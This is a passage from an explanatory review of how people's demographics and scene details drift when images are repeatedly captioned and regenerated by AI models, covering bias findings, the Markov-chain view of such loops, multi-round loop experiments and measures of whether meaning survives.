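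The same caption can skew toward women with one generator and away from women with another. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 400 images with each of four neutral prompts on two commercial generators. For "a person, photorealistic", 99% of the people from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image were women, against 36% from GPT Image 1.5. Small changes in wording also had a large effect with GPT Image 1.5, which produced 0.8% women for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone". The two generators gave more similar results for ethnicity and age. Software classified about 96% of all the people as white, and the average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

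The formula has so far assumed that the generator draws the trait when the caption states it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of three prompts for the same scene: one left a trait open, one asked for the stereotype and one asked for its opposite. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's pictures from the open prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. For example, "a woman mover helping with relocation" produced a man in every picture sampled. Stable Diffusion 3 had an even larger gap between the two rates.

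Suppose half of 100 photographs of movers show women and every caption correctly states the sex, so m = 1. At those rates, about 64 of the new pictures would show a man and only 27 or 28 a woman, with the rest unclear, whereas the formula predicts no drift. The rates are averages over many kinds of trait, and Dai and colleagues deliberately kept scenes in which Qwen-Image had a stereotyped default, so ordinary captions should do better. But naming the trait in the caption, one of the remedies Dogan and colleagues propose, doesn't always prevent drift.

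### Recognizing emotions and sports afterward

Dogan and colleagues also tested whether captioning a photograph and generating a new picture from the caption affected later recognition of the emotion or activity shown. They had LLaVA-NeXT choose a label from a list for each original and each new picture, and counted the answer as correct if it matched the original photograph's label.

For happy faces in RAF-DB, accuracy fell from 82.7% on the originals to 46.8% on the new pictures for men, and from 84.7% to 53.4% for women. The model that wrote the captions no longer classified about half of the new faces as happy, which is semantic drift in the only detail it had been instructed to describe. PHASE showed no drop this large. Accuracy for happiness there stayed at about 76% for men and fell from 87.6% to 81.2% for women. Accuracy for anger did not clearly change in either collection.

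Accuracy in recognizing sports was higher in the generated images, rising from 70.7% to 84.1% for men and from 66.7% to 75.7% for women, perhaps because the generator draws more typical sports scenes than photographers capture. The gap between the sexes widened from 4.0 to 8.4 points, which Dogan and colleagues take to mean that better accuracy can come with less fairness. That may be true in general, but the evidence here is weak because only 330 of the original sports images showed women and the study's statistical model did not test whether the gap had changed. If the images are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the widening is about −2 to 11 points. The gap for happiness widened in RAF-DB and narrowed in PHASE, so there is no consistent pattern.

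### How far to trust the measurements

People labeled the original photographs for the "before" figures, but LLaVA-NeXT, which also wrote the captions, labeled the new pictures for the "after" figures. If the model tends to label smiling faces as female, or lined faces as young, that tendency would look like drift. Using it to label the original photographs too would have separated labeling bias from real change, but Dogan and colleagues don't report doing this.

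Evidence from similar models suggests that labeling errors matter much more for age than for sex. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten trained people label 1,000 generated images and compared their labels with those of several vision-language models. Four general-purpose models without special training were right about sex in 97% to 100% of cases, about race in 74% to 89%, and about age in only 32% to 82%, even with just three age groups. LLaVA-NeXT was not among them, but if it is about as accurate, labeling errors cannot explain the 33-point rise in the share of women. They also can't easily explain the fall in the share of Asian faces from 16.37% to 0.65%, since the model would have to miss nearly all of them. The shift toward youth is less certain, at least in its size. The low average ages Balestri reported make a real shift plausible, but software estimated those ages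 too.

The list for ethnicity was also crude, with only Caucasian, African-American and Asian and no "unsure" option, so every face had to go into one of the three. People also find ethnicity harder to judge than sex. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.74 for race, lower than for sex.

The instruction itself is a more basic limit, because a captioner told to ignore other aspects will leave out age and sex, which pushes m down and drift up. The results therefore describe a pipeline built around emotions and activities, and an operator who asked for a full description of the person would probably see less drift. There can be good reasons for neutral captions, however. *BioPro* (2025), a method for reducing gender bias in captioners, penalizes gendered words when a person's sex is unclear in the photograph, but it also penalizes a captioner that changes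 how often it uses them when the sex is visible. A developer who only rewarded the word "person" would get a captioner that looks fairer on its own but leaves the person's sex to the generator more often.

Dogan and colleagues tried to find the cause of the drift with heatmaps, which show the parts of a photograph that most influenced the emotion or activity the captioner assigned. They worry about how much weight hair and background received. For sports, the average weights were 0.23 each for hair and face, and 0.27 each for body and background. But equal weighting would give each region 0.25, so these averages are weak evidence of whether the captioner relied on shortcuts. The heatmaps also cover only the captioner, but the generator mostly determined people's sex in the new images, because the captions rarely stated it.

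### When demographic drift is a safety matter

A drift figure measures distance from the original photographs, which aren't necessarily a good standard. Only 9% of the people in PHASE's sports images were women, compared with 20% in the generated set. A magazine illustrating an article on amateur sports might well prefer the generated set. Luo and colleagues instead compare generated people with world population figures and US job statistics, but they call these "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets". Dai and colleagues also warn that their labels "do not define a correct demographic mix for an image". The drift figures therefore show whether meaning survived, not whether the result is harmful.

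These changes are most clearly a safety problem when a person or system relies on the pictures for information about people. Suppose a company is training an alarm to detect falls in care homes. To protect residents' privacy, it replaces its photographs with new pictures generated from captions such as "a person lying on the floor next to a bed". If most of the people in the new pictures look about thirty, the alarm may learn too little about how old people fall, and a resident whose fall it misses could lie on the floor for hours. A greeting-card designer who wanted pictures of grandparents and got thirty-year-olds would have a quality problem instead, and would notice it at once.

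It is uncertain how often training new models on generated images leads to harm. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the real images in two training sets with Stable Diffusion pictures made from the existing captions, then trained new models on the mixtures. In the model that matches images with text, some gaps between age groups grew, some gaps between men and women shrank, and half of the results had no clear trend. One of two captioning models became more biased by skin tone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original data were already so skewed that the generated pictures added little bias, and that blurry faces hid people's traits from the new models. Better generators have largely fixed the blurry faces, so these mixed results are only weak reassurance today.

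Some researchers see harm even when no decision depends on the pictures. Luo and colleagues argue that generators can reinforce stereotypes and erase groups from view. The fall in RAF-DB's happy Asian faces, from about one in six to one in 150, is an example of erasure. This hardly matters in a single mood board, but it matters more in a service that supplies illustrations for textbooks or health leaflets, where readers may conclude that the advice isn't meant for them.

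The evidence for harmful stereotypes in Dogan and colleagues' results is weaker than the evidence for erasure. They link the shift toward women to the idea that women are more emotional, but neutral faces shifted toward women too. They also link the larger numbers of Black and female faces among the angry pictures to an old stereotype about angry Black women. But the Black share rose by only 2.5 points for anger, compared with 11.6 for happiness, and anger in PHASE showed no such pattern. Luo and colleagues distinguish a generator that draws the same dominant group whatever the prompt from one that ties good or bad traits to particular groups. The shift toward women fits the first kind better.

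For an individual, the same change can be trivial or serious. A man who turns his portrait into a cartoon and gets a woman back can just try again. But suppose a volunteer puts a photograph of a missing man of seventy through the same process to get a sharper picture for a poster. The new face may be that of a young woman, which anyone would catch. A smaller change, such as to a man of fifty with a similar coat, is more dangerous because the volunteer might not notice it and print the picture.

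## What happens over many rounds

The volunteer with the missing man's photograph would probably stop after one or two attempts, but an automatic loop sometimes runs for hundreds of rounds. Each round uses the same two models, so a detail they tend to drop in the first round is at risk again in every later one.

### A loop as a chain

If the models and their instructions stay fixed, the loop is a Markov chain, meaning that the next picture depends only on the current picture and on chance. Earlier pictures matter only through what the current one has kept of them. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, used Markov chains to study how a language changes as each learner learns it from the previous one. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, applied them to image models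 that receive their own output.

Take the lake photograph with its warning sign again, but with a better pipeline than before. If a picture has a readable sign, the next one also has a sign 95% of the time. If a picture has no sign, the next one gains one 1% of the time. Let s_n be the probability that the picture after n rounds has a sign. Then:

s_{n+1} = 0.95 × s_n + 0.01 × (1 − s_n)

| Rounds | Chance of a sign if the original had one | Chance of a sign if it had none |
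|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | 61.6% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 15.9% |
| 100 | 16.8% | 16.6% |

After 100 rounds the two columns are almost equal, so you can learn very little from the last picture about whether the original had a sign. Both columns approach one in six, the level at which signs disappear as often as new ones appear. This level is the rate of gain divided by the sum of the rates of gain and loss, 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05).

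The gap between the columns shrinks each round by a factor of 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.94. If both rates were halved, the chain would take about twice as many rounds to reach the same one in six. In the weaker pipeline described earlier, where a sign survived about one round trip in four, the chance of a sign falls to 2.6% after three rounds.

In demographic drift, each round multiplies the original image's influence by m, the fraction of captions that convey the trait. For sex in PHASE's happy scenes, m was about 18%. If m and the generator's default stayed the same, about 3% of the original's influence would remain after two rounds (0.18 × 0.18).

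Some chains always keep some trace of where they started. Griffiths and Kalish describe "sinks", states that a chain can enter but not leave. If a chain has several sinks, its starting point affects which one it ends in. Similarly, when Vats and colleagues repeatedly applied CycleGAN, a model that turns horses into zebras and back, different pictures settled into different groups. A chain can also alternate between states forever. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models asked to paraphrase their own paraphrases tend to fall into repeating cycles.

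Increasing the information passed on in each round can also preserve the original content. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that a chain of learners can keep its first language if each learner gets slightly more data than the one before. A loop with a fixed caption limit does not provide this growth. It also does not reuse the original image in later rounds. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), by contrast, the describing model receives the target image every turn and sends the generator corrections.

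### Chains of people

Psychologists have studied similar chains in people. In the serial reproduction experiments that Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, one person reproduced a story or picture from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. The versions lost details and came to fit what the participants expected.

Griffiths and Kalish explain mathematically why this can happen. Each of their imaginary learners hears some sentences and infers which language produced them. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible language before hearing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

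P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a language and d is the sentences heard. If each learner picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities, the frequencies of the languages eventually match the prior, whatever language the chain started with, and further rounds leave them unchanged. This happens because every learner uses the prior, while only the first hears the original sentences.

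People behave roughly as this theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, each person in a chain learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous person's answers. In most chains, the answers moved toward a rising straight line, even when the first person had learned a falling line or random pairs.

The captioner and generator could behave like Griffiths and Kalish's language learners, whose languages eventually reflect only the learners' prior. If the captioner's p(c | x) and the generator's p(x | c) both came from one shared distribution of pictures and captions, the loop would eventually produce each picture as often as that distribution predicts. Developers usually train the two models separately, however, so their probabilities may not fit a single distribution. Griffiths and Kalish's result also fails when learners always choose the most probable language instead of sampling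 one according to its probability. The outcome then depends on how much information passes between learners as well as on the prior.

### Seven hundred loops

Hintze and colleagues ran the largest experiment on where caption-then-generate loops end up. They used a search procedure to select 100 prompts, each at most 30 words long, that differed as much as possible from one another. SDXL drew a picture from each prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Starting from each prompt, they ran the loop for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs. Temperature controls how random the captioner's word choices are.

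The captions quickly moved away from their starting prompts, with the cosine distance leveling off at about 0.85 for the lowest temperatures and 0.87 for the highest. The starting prompts were deliberately different and on average 0.90 apart, so a run ended almost as far from its own prompt as the prompts were from each other.

Some of that distance probably comes from the prompts. One described a plan that "will seem impossible to achieve", which no picture can show. Hintze and colleagues left the first image out of their analysis because such elaborate prompts are hard to recover from a picture.

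The distance between consecutive captions leveled off after about 20 rounds, at about 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones, so the captions kept changing at a steady rate.

One run started with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal as military action loomed. Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, a news story from the Australian Science Media Centre, describes the first image as a stylized man in a suit on a background of newsprint, the 34th as a classical library, and the 100th as a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes the result as a bland interior with no people, no drama and no real sense of time or place.

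Each intermediate step was plausible. Newsprint led to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and then to a grand room. But much of the political meaning was already gone near the start of the loop, since a man in a suit on newsprint could illustrate almost any story about politics or business.

### Twelve themes, more or less

Hintze and colleagues grouped the final captions and found 12 themes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial interiors, sports and food. They call the results "visual elevator music" and suspect that the themes reflect common subjects in the models' training photographs.

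The number 12 is partly a matter of judgment. The grouping method, k-means, divides the captions into however many groups the researcher asks for, and more groups always fit more tightly. Hintze and colleagues chose the number with the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding groups stops improving the fit much. When the fit improves gradually, that point isn't clearly defined.

The paper reports 15 to 20 groups for each temperature, although its text also gives 14 for one of them. Pooling all 700 runs produced only 12 groups, which the paper interprets as a sign that the temperatures share the same endpoints. But if one temperature really had 15 separate themes, the pooled set would have at least 15. The 12 groups are better understood as broad categories, and the summary's claim that all runs reached "nearly identical visuals" is too strong, because the groups include both cathedrals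 and food.

Hintze and colleagues don't report two simple checks that would strengthen the case for shared endpoints. One is the average distance between the final captions, which should be well below the 0.90 between the starting prompts. The other is whether the same prompt led to the same theme at different temperatures. If it did, the loops would have reduced each prompt to a theme without losing it entirely. For example, a prime minister's office and a luxurious sitting room are both formal interiors.

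The longer runs don't answer this question either. Hintze and colleagues extended some loops to 1,000 rounds but did not analyze them systematically. Milton reports that the images became consistent after about 100 rounds, but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic theme several hundred rounds later. If so, a loop can eventually leave a theme, though it may take a long time, and the themes are not true sinks. In that case, 100 rounds may be too short to show how often a loop visits each theme.

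### Does the captioner or the generator drive the drift?

Hintze and colleagues also paired four generators with four captioners and ran each of the 16 pairs from the same 40 prompts. All the pairs ended in generic images again. An analysis of variance then divided up the differences between the 640 runs in how much the text changed from one round to the next:

| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
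|---|---|
| Choice of captioner | 13.6% |
| Choice of generator | 0.2% |
| Particular pairing of the two | 0.8% |
| Everything else | about 85% |

The captioner's effect is too large to be chance, while the generator's is indistinguishable from zero. But most of the variation was between runs that used the same two models, so it must come from the starting prompt and from luck. The analysis didn't separate prompt effects from luck, although it could have because prompts were repeated.

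The result also concerns only the size of each step, which is weak evidence of what a loop loses or where it ends. Hintze and colleagues measured the steps on captions, so a captioner that changes its wording each time will produce larger steps even if the pictures hardly change. This makes the measure more likely to find an effect of the captioner. The four generators were also closely related, all built on Stable Diffusion designs, and the clock test showed that generators can differ much more.

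A different measure points slightly the other way. Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, scored how well text and image matched at each step. The average was 0.46 when GPT-4o described a picture and 0.40 when DALL·E 3 drew one, so the generator seemed to lose a little more. There is no good evidence that improving the captioner alone would stop the drift.

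### Larger models drift too

LLaVA and SDXL both date from 2023, and the LLaVA version that Hintze and colleagues used is small. Conde and colleagues tested a stronger pair, GPT-4o as the captioner and DALL·E 3 as the generator. They started from 60 photographs, ten each of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants, and continued each run until it had 40 pictures, including the original. The original subject still appeared in 68.3% of the pictures after ten rounds, 50% after 20 and 40% at the end.

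The results were not always bland. One run started with a photograph of a child with a red frisbee on a beach, and the child was gone by the fifth round. The final image showed a cosmic scene of robed figures gathered beneath a glowing mandala.

Conde and colleagues conclude that the loops drift away without converging. Pictures from different runs were no more alike at the end than at the beginning, and the similarity between consecutive pictures leveled off instead of continuing to rise. Their measurements are closer to those of Hintze and colleagues than their conclusions are. Both groups found that the amount of change between consecutive pictures leveled off, but Hintze and colleagues interpreted this as an equilibrium, while Conde and colleagues interpreted it as a failure to converge.

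The average similarity between runs is also a weak test for whether runs converge on a dozen shared themes. If runs were spread evenly over 12 themes, only about one pair in 12 would share a theme, so the average would barely rise.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. Hintze and colleagues asked for a short description "in vivid, artistic terms", while Conde and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 tokens and asked GPT-4o to respect the style of the image. A short, artistic caption gives the captioner more freedom than a long, faithful one. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through 50 rounds of language models and found that texts shifted more strongly toward the models' habits when the task was looser. The effect was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Hintze and colleagues also tried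 longer descriptions, but couldn't compare the drift because their similarity scores behave differently for texts of different lengths.

Meaning can break down much sooner than round 20. *Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five-round loops with GPT-4o and DALL·E 3. Even when a loop started with a single common object, the object disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. At a constant rate, that would be about 6% per round, close to the rate of loss in the lake example. Of 400 pairs of objects, 246 did not stay together through all five rounds.

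Zhao and colleagues then ran the same pairs on systems from two Chinese companies, StepFun and Alibaba (Qwen). The rates at which the pairs stayed together correlated at about 0.5 between any two of the three systems, so systems from different companies seem to share some tendencies, but far from all.

No one appears to have repeated Hintze and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models. The nearest evidence concerns single pictures. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 repeatedly drew rings and hearts for "marriage" and open arms or released birds for "freedom", while other models produced different images. Recent generators still have stock motifs, but this doesn't show that a loop would end in them. Systems also drift at different speeds. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that some unified models drift within a few rounds while others stay stable. Passing the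 image itself doesn't guarantee stability either, since *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) reports that quality degrades when the model's outputs become its next inputs.

The evidence for drift over many rounds is strong, at least for models up to 2024. There is much weaker evidence that loops end in the same dozen scenes, and it comes from one group's work with older open models.

### What bland endings mean for safety

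A sitting room with red sofas would rightly pass any output filter, and if an artist's loop produces one, the result is at worst dull. But suppose a local council uses a loop to keep producing new illustrations for its flood warnings. If the pictures turn into pretty riverside villages, residents may stop connecting them with danger, even though each picture is harmless on its own.

The objects that matter in an emergency may well be the most likely to disappear over many rounds. In Conde and colleagues' experiment, people, trains and apples appeared in around 80% of the pictures from runs that started with them, but fire hydrants appeared in only 28%. The researchers suggest the difference may come from how important an object is in the training data. If they are right, rare hazards and unusual safety equipment would be among the first things to disappear.

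The same process could remove harmful content. In Perez and colleagues' text chains, toxicity scores quickly fell to near zero, and the pull toward low toxicity was stronger than the pull toward a particular length, difficulty or positive tone. This held across six language models and 20 starting texts that ranged from harmless to toxic. An image-caption loop that starts with a violent picture might likewise drift to a quiet landscape.

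But that would be a poor safety measure. Perez and colleagues' classifier detects rude or disrespectful language, so polite instructions for hurting someone could score as harmless. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the pull away from toxicity, so models with different training may behave differently. The image experiments did not measure how quickly violent or sexual content fades, and the first few pictures could keep all of it. Even a loop that reliably turned a photograph of an assault into a cathedral interior would destroy the photograph's value as evidence.

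The early rounds are probably more dangerous than the hundredth because small changes are harder to notice, as with the missing man's poster. After three rounds, the image of the mountain lake may still show the jetty and mountains and be missing only the sign.

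## How researchers measure whether meaning survives

It is rarely practical for people to inspect every picture in a loop, so researchers rely mostly on automatic scores. Some scores compare embeddings of the original with embeddings of later outputs. Others check answers to questions about the new picture against known answers. A good safety score would drop sharply when the lake photograph loses its warning sign and hardly move when the jetty changes color.

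### Comparing every output with the start

Mollah and colleagues developed the Semantic Drift Protocol, which runs two chains for each captioned image in a set. In the text-first chain, the model draws the caption, describes the drawing, draws that description, and so on. The image-first chain starts with the model describing the original image. Each drawing or description counts as one generation, so a round trip takes two.

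The later outputs are texts and images, and so are the starting points, which gives four comparisons:

| Chain | Starting point | Later outputs | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-first | Caption | Captions | MPNet |
| Text-first | Caption | Images | CLIP |
| Image-first | Image | Images | DINO |
| Image-first | Image | Captions | CLIP |

MPNet embeds text, and DINO embeds images. CLIP embeds both in a form that lets researchers compare a text directly with an image.

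For each comparison, let S(g) be the average similarity to the starting point at generation g, over the whole set. The Mean Cumulative Drift (MCD) over G generations is then:

MCD = (1/G) × [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(G)]

If the similarities over four generations are 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the MCD is 2.20 / 4 = 0.55. The overall score is the mean of the four MCDs. Despite the name, a higher MCD means less drift. *LatentUMM* (2026) instead reports 1 minus the similarity after the last step, so a lower number means less drift.

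A chain that stayed at 0.55 for all four generations would have the same MCD as the one that fell to 0.40, even though the second chain has lost more by the end. An earlier method avoids this by giving later rounds more weight. Cao, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *GenCeption*, had a model describe a picture, had a generator redraw it, and repeated this for T round trips. If s(t) is the similarity between the original picture and the one after round trip t, their score is:

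GC@T = [1 × s(1) + 2 × s(2) + … + T × s(T)] / (1 + 2 + … + T)

With the same four similarities, the falling chain scores 5.0 / 10 = 0.50 and the steady one still scores 0.55. Neither formula suits every purpose. For example, someone who will print the picture from the first round trip needs only s(1).

### What counts as a high score

*GenCeption* compared captioners using a fixed generator. After three round trips with DALL·E 3, seven captioners had average scores ranging from 0.225 for LLaVA-7B to 0.368 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cao and colleagues also scored a single round trip with Google's Imagen 2 in place of DALL·E 3. The captioners' ranking hardly changed, so OpenAI's captioners had not benefited from being paired with an OpenAI generator.

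Five people then described 70 of the pictures under the same instructions. After one round trip, the pictures generated from their descriptions scored 0.588, compared with 0.483 for the best model on the same pictures. The gap was wider for pictures containing code, calculations or other text, at 0.536 against 0.408. These captioners are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better, but the human score still shows that even careful descriptions can score far below 1. A new picture has its own composition, lighting and style, and these differences lower the similarity even when those features don't need to be preserved.

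Similarity scores can stay well above 0 even when the caption is wrong. *Image2Text2Image* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a single round trip to grade captions without needing human-written ones for comparison. In an earlier version of the method, *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation* (2024), images generated from correct captions had an average similarity of about 0.67 to the originals, while those generated from incorrect captions averaged about 0.47. A similarity of 0.47 therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the meaning survived.

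The four comparisons in the Semantic Drift Protocol are also hard to combine, because the embedding models use different parts of the similarity scale. CLIP similarities between a picture and a caption tend to be low even when the caption is good. In a test of six newer models on four sets of images, described below, the averages were all between 0.27 and 0.36. A similarity of 0.30 would be respectable between a picture and a caption but very poor between two captions. The overall MCD can be used to rank models that went through the same test, but it doesn't measure what percentage of the meaning was kept.

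### Counting objects, colors and positions

Mollah and colleagues' second score, Multi-Generation GenEval (MGG), checks specific facts. It extends GenEval, an existing test for image generators whose prompts follow patterns such as "a photo of a [color] [object]". An object-detection model examines the generated image and checks whether it fits the prompt. There are six tasks:

- drawing one named object
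- drawing two named objects
- drawing the right number of objects
- placing one object correctly relative to another
- giving an object the right color
- giving each of several objects its own color

MGG repeats these checks along a chain of 20 generations. It averages accuracy over the six tasks at each generation, then over all the generations. Mollah and colleagues used longer versions of the GenEval prompts because longer prompts are closer to the captions that models write.

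MGG is easier to interpret than MCD because a failed check shows what went wrong. If the prompt asked for a cup to the left of a plate and the cup is now on the right, the position check fails, even if the pictures look similar overall. But the checks cover only simple facts about common objects, so they would not detect that a label has become illegible.

### What happened to seven models

Mollah and colleagues tested five unified models (BAGEL, Show-o, VILA-U and two versions of Janus), the partly shared model BLIP3-o, and a pair of separate models, LLaVA and SDXL. They measured MCD on 400 image-text pairs. Half came from NoCaps, which contains nearly 400 kinds of object missing from COCO, and half from DOCCI, whose captions cover fine details such as counts, positions and written text.

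BAGEL drifted least on both scores and VILA-U drifted most. When captions were compared, the best models started with a similarity of about 0.65 to 0.70. BAGEL was still at about 0.65 at the end, while VILA-U had fallen below 0.40. A model's results after one step poorly predicted its later results. Janus 1.3B's image similarity started at 0.6 but ended low, and Show-o began with about the same object accuracy as BAGEL but lost more of it later.

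The reason for BAGEL's lead is uncertain because the seven models differ in many ways at once. Mollah and colleagues suggest its size, design and training data. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active at a time, while Show-o has 1.3 billion. VILA-U's objects may also be harder to recognize in the next description because it generates images at 256 by 256 pixels, while most of the others generate them at 1024 by 1024.

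The examples illustrate six kinds of loss:

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Position | The model ignored where a clock was supposed to be |
| Object | A baseball bat became a spoon |
| Style | A realistic picture became a cartoon |
| Number | Four clocks became many |
| Invention | A city appeared around an empty road |
| Color | A brown bus became yellow |

Performance fell most for positions and for matching colors to objects. Captions often omitted the exact count, for instance when "three dogs" became "some dogs".

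The pair of LLaVA and SDXL did well on MGG but poorly on MCD. Mollah and colleagues conclude that it can draw particular objects while losing the scene as a whole. This is plausible, but MGG used simple prompts about a few objects while MCD used detailed photographs, which may explain part of the contrast. The pair didn't keep objects reliably either, since in the two-object task it could no longer draw both consistently after only a few generations.

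People also rated and ranked single descriptions and single drawings without knowing which model had produced them. Most models described better than they drew. For about 10% of the samples, BAGEL gave a good description and a poor drawing, and it never did the reverse. The models' average human ranks agreed well with their overall MCD, with a correlation stronger than −0.80 for both descriptions and drawings (negative because the best rank is 1). For drawings, the ordinary GenEval score correlated at −0.753 with the human ranks, and MGG correlated more strongly.

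This is limited support for the scores, though Mollah and colleagues take it as validation. With seven models, a correlation of −0.80 has a 95% interval from about −0.97 to −0.12, and the difference between GenEval and MGG could easily be due to chance. The human raters also judged one step rather than a chain. Their rankings support using MCD to tell good models from bad ones, but they don't show that every drop in the score reflects a change a person would notice, or that the score drops for every change a person would object to.

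### Answering the original question from the new picture

A more direct test is whether a model can answer questions about the original image by looking only at the new one. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, tested this with a method they call Self-Generative-Understanding (SGU). It uses existing sets of images with questions and known answers. The model first describes the image in detail. In a fresh session, it draws a new image from that description alone. In a third session, it answers the original question using only the new image. The SGU score is the percentage of correct answers.

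The researchers compared six unified models on four sets of questions. The table gives the average over all four and the results for OCR-VQA, a set about text in images. "Share kept" is the average SGU score divided by the average accuracy on the original images.

| Model | Average, original | Average, SGU | Share kept | OCR-VQA, original | OCR-VQA, SGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 76% | 79.4 | 56.6 |
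| BAGEL-7B | 74.3 | 53.0 | 71% | 74.6 | 53.4 |
| Ovis-U1 | 73.1 | 48.7 | 67% | 79.0 | 34.7 |
| Show-o2-7B | 63.3 | 46.6 | 74% | 63.4 | 30.3 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 58.8 | 44.4 | 75% | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 73.9 | 44.1 | 60% | 81.3 | 28.7 |

UniWorld-V1 was the best of the six at reading text in the original images and the worst after the round trip. Scores on general questions fell much less. On MMBench, which covers everyday perception and reasoning, BAGEL's score fell from 85.5 to 76.4. The OCR-VQA column is more relevant to safety because warning labels are written text.

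The share kept doesn't measure how much information survived, because some questions can be answered correctly without information from the original. Some are multiple-choice, so a model can guess, and others have an answer that the generator's default will often supply. Running the questions with no picture would show how many correct answers arise this way. Janus-Pro has the second-highest share kept partly because it answered fewer questions correctly to begin with.

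Zhang and colleagues then replaced parts of the process, using about 200 OCR-VQA questions. Scores rose by 12 to 39 points, depending on the model, when Qwen-Image-2512 drew the pictures. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the descriptions, scores changed by −3 to +2 points. For text, poor drawing therefore seems to be a larger problem in these models than poor description, and better generators should fix much of it.

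Another of their tests suggests that scores from captions alone can exaggerate what the captions left out. OmniGen2 answered 79.4% of the OCR-VQA questions correctly from the original images, 60.1% from its own descriptions without any new picture, and 56.6% from the pictures it drew. By these scores, the descriptions would account for 19 of the 23 points lost. But when Qwen-Image-2512 drew pictures from OmniGen2's descriptions, OmniGen2 answered 69.2% correctly. That test used a smaller set that was slightly easier, but only by about 3 points. A picture can't contain more information about the original than the description it was drawn from, so the descriptions must have contained more than the 60.1% score indicates. OmniGen2 probably answers better from a picture than from a paragraph.

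### Similarity can stay high when a vital detail is gone

Averaging similarity scores over many pictures hides rare changes. If one of 400 photographs loses its warning sign and its similarity to the original falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the average falls by only 0.0005. A system that changed the color of the walls in every picture could easily lower the average by 0.05, so it would look a hundred times worse.

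The score for the one photograph may also fall only slightly. *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation* presents this example as a success. Human annotators wrote five captions for a photograph of three cows on a street, and three of those captions also mentioned people. The model's caption, "Black and white photo of three cows walking down a street", omitted them. The image generated from it still scored 0.77, above the 0.67 average for correct captions. The omission hardly matters for a greeting card, but it would be the most important error in an image meant to train a driving system to stop for pedestrians.

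Zhang and colleagues' results show how well similarity scores track correct answers. For the six models on OCR-VQA, the CLIP similarity between old and new pictures correlated with the SGU score at about 0.88. That is good evidence that image similarity can help rank models, although six is a small number. The similarity between the description and the original picture correlated with the SGU score at about −0.17, and UniWorld-V1 had the highest such similarity but the lowest SGU score. That makes sense, because this measure doesn't involve the new picture and so can't reflect what the generator loses. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) adds that text and image embeddings differ systematically even when their content matches, which is another reason to compare pictures with pictures.

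### The missing "no"

Embedding models have particular trouble with negation. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that CLIP and similar models give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same embedding. In one test, a model had to pick the correct description of an image out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what was present, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. Larger versions of CLIP did no better. CLIP often picked a sentence that wrongly denied something visible, apparently because the sentence named the right object.

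Embeddings do contain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that putting "not" before a word changed the embedding by about 31% of its length. The change pointed slightly away from pictures that contained the thing (−0.017 on average) and slightly toward pictures that didn't (+0.008). Both shifts are in the right direction, but they make almost no difference to the similarity. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) also found a direction linked to negation inside CLIP, and used it to make the model respond better to negated queries without retraining.

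This weakness affects the Semantic Drift Protocol because two of its four comparisons use CLIP to match text with images. If a photograph shows a high platform without a guard rail, the captions "a platform with no guard rail" and "a platform with a guard rail" could get nearly the same score. Comparing the captions with each other may not help much. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes "negation blindness" in general-purpose text encoders, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes retraining a version of MPNet to handle negation. DINO avoids this problem because it doesn't use text, but a thin rail takes up little of the picture and may have little effect on the score.

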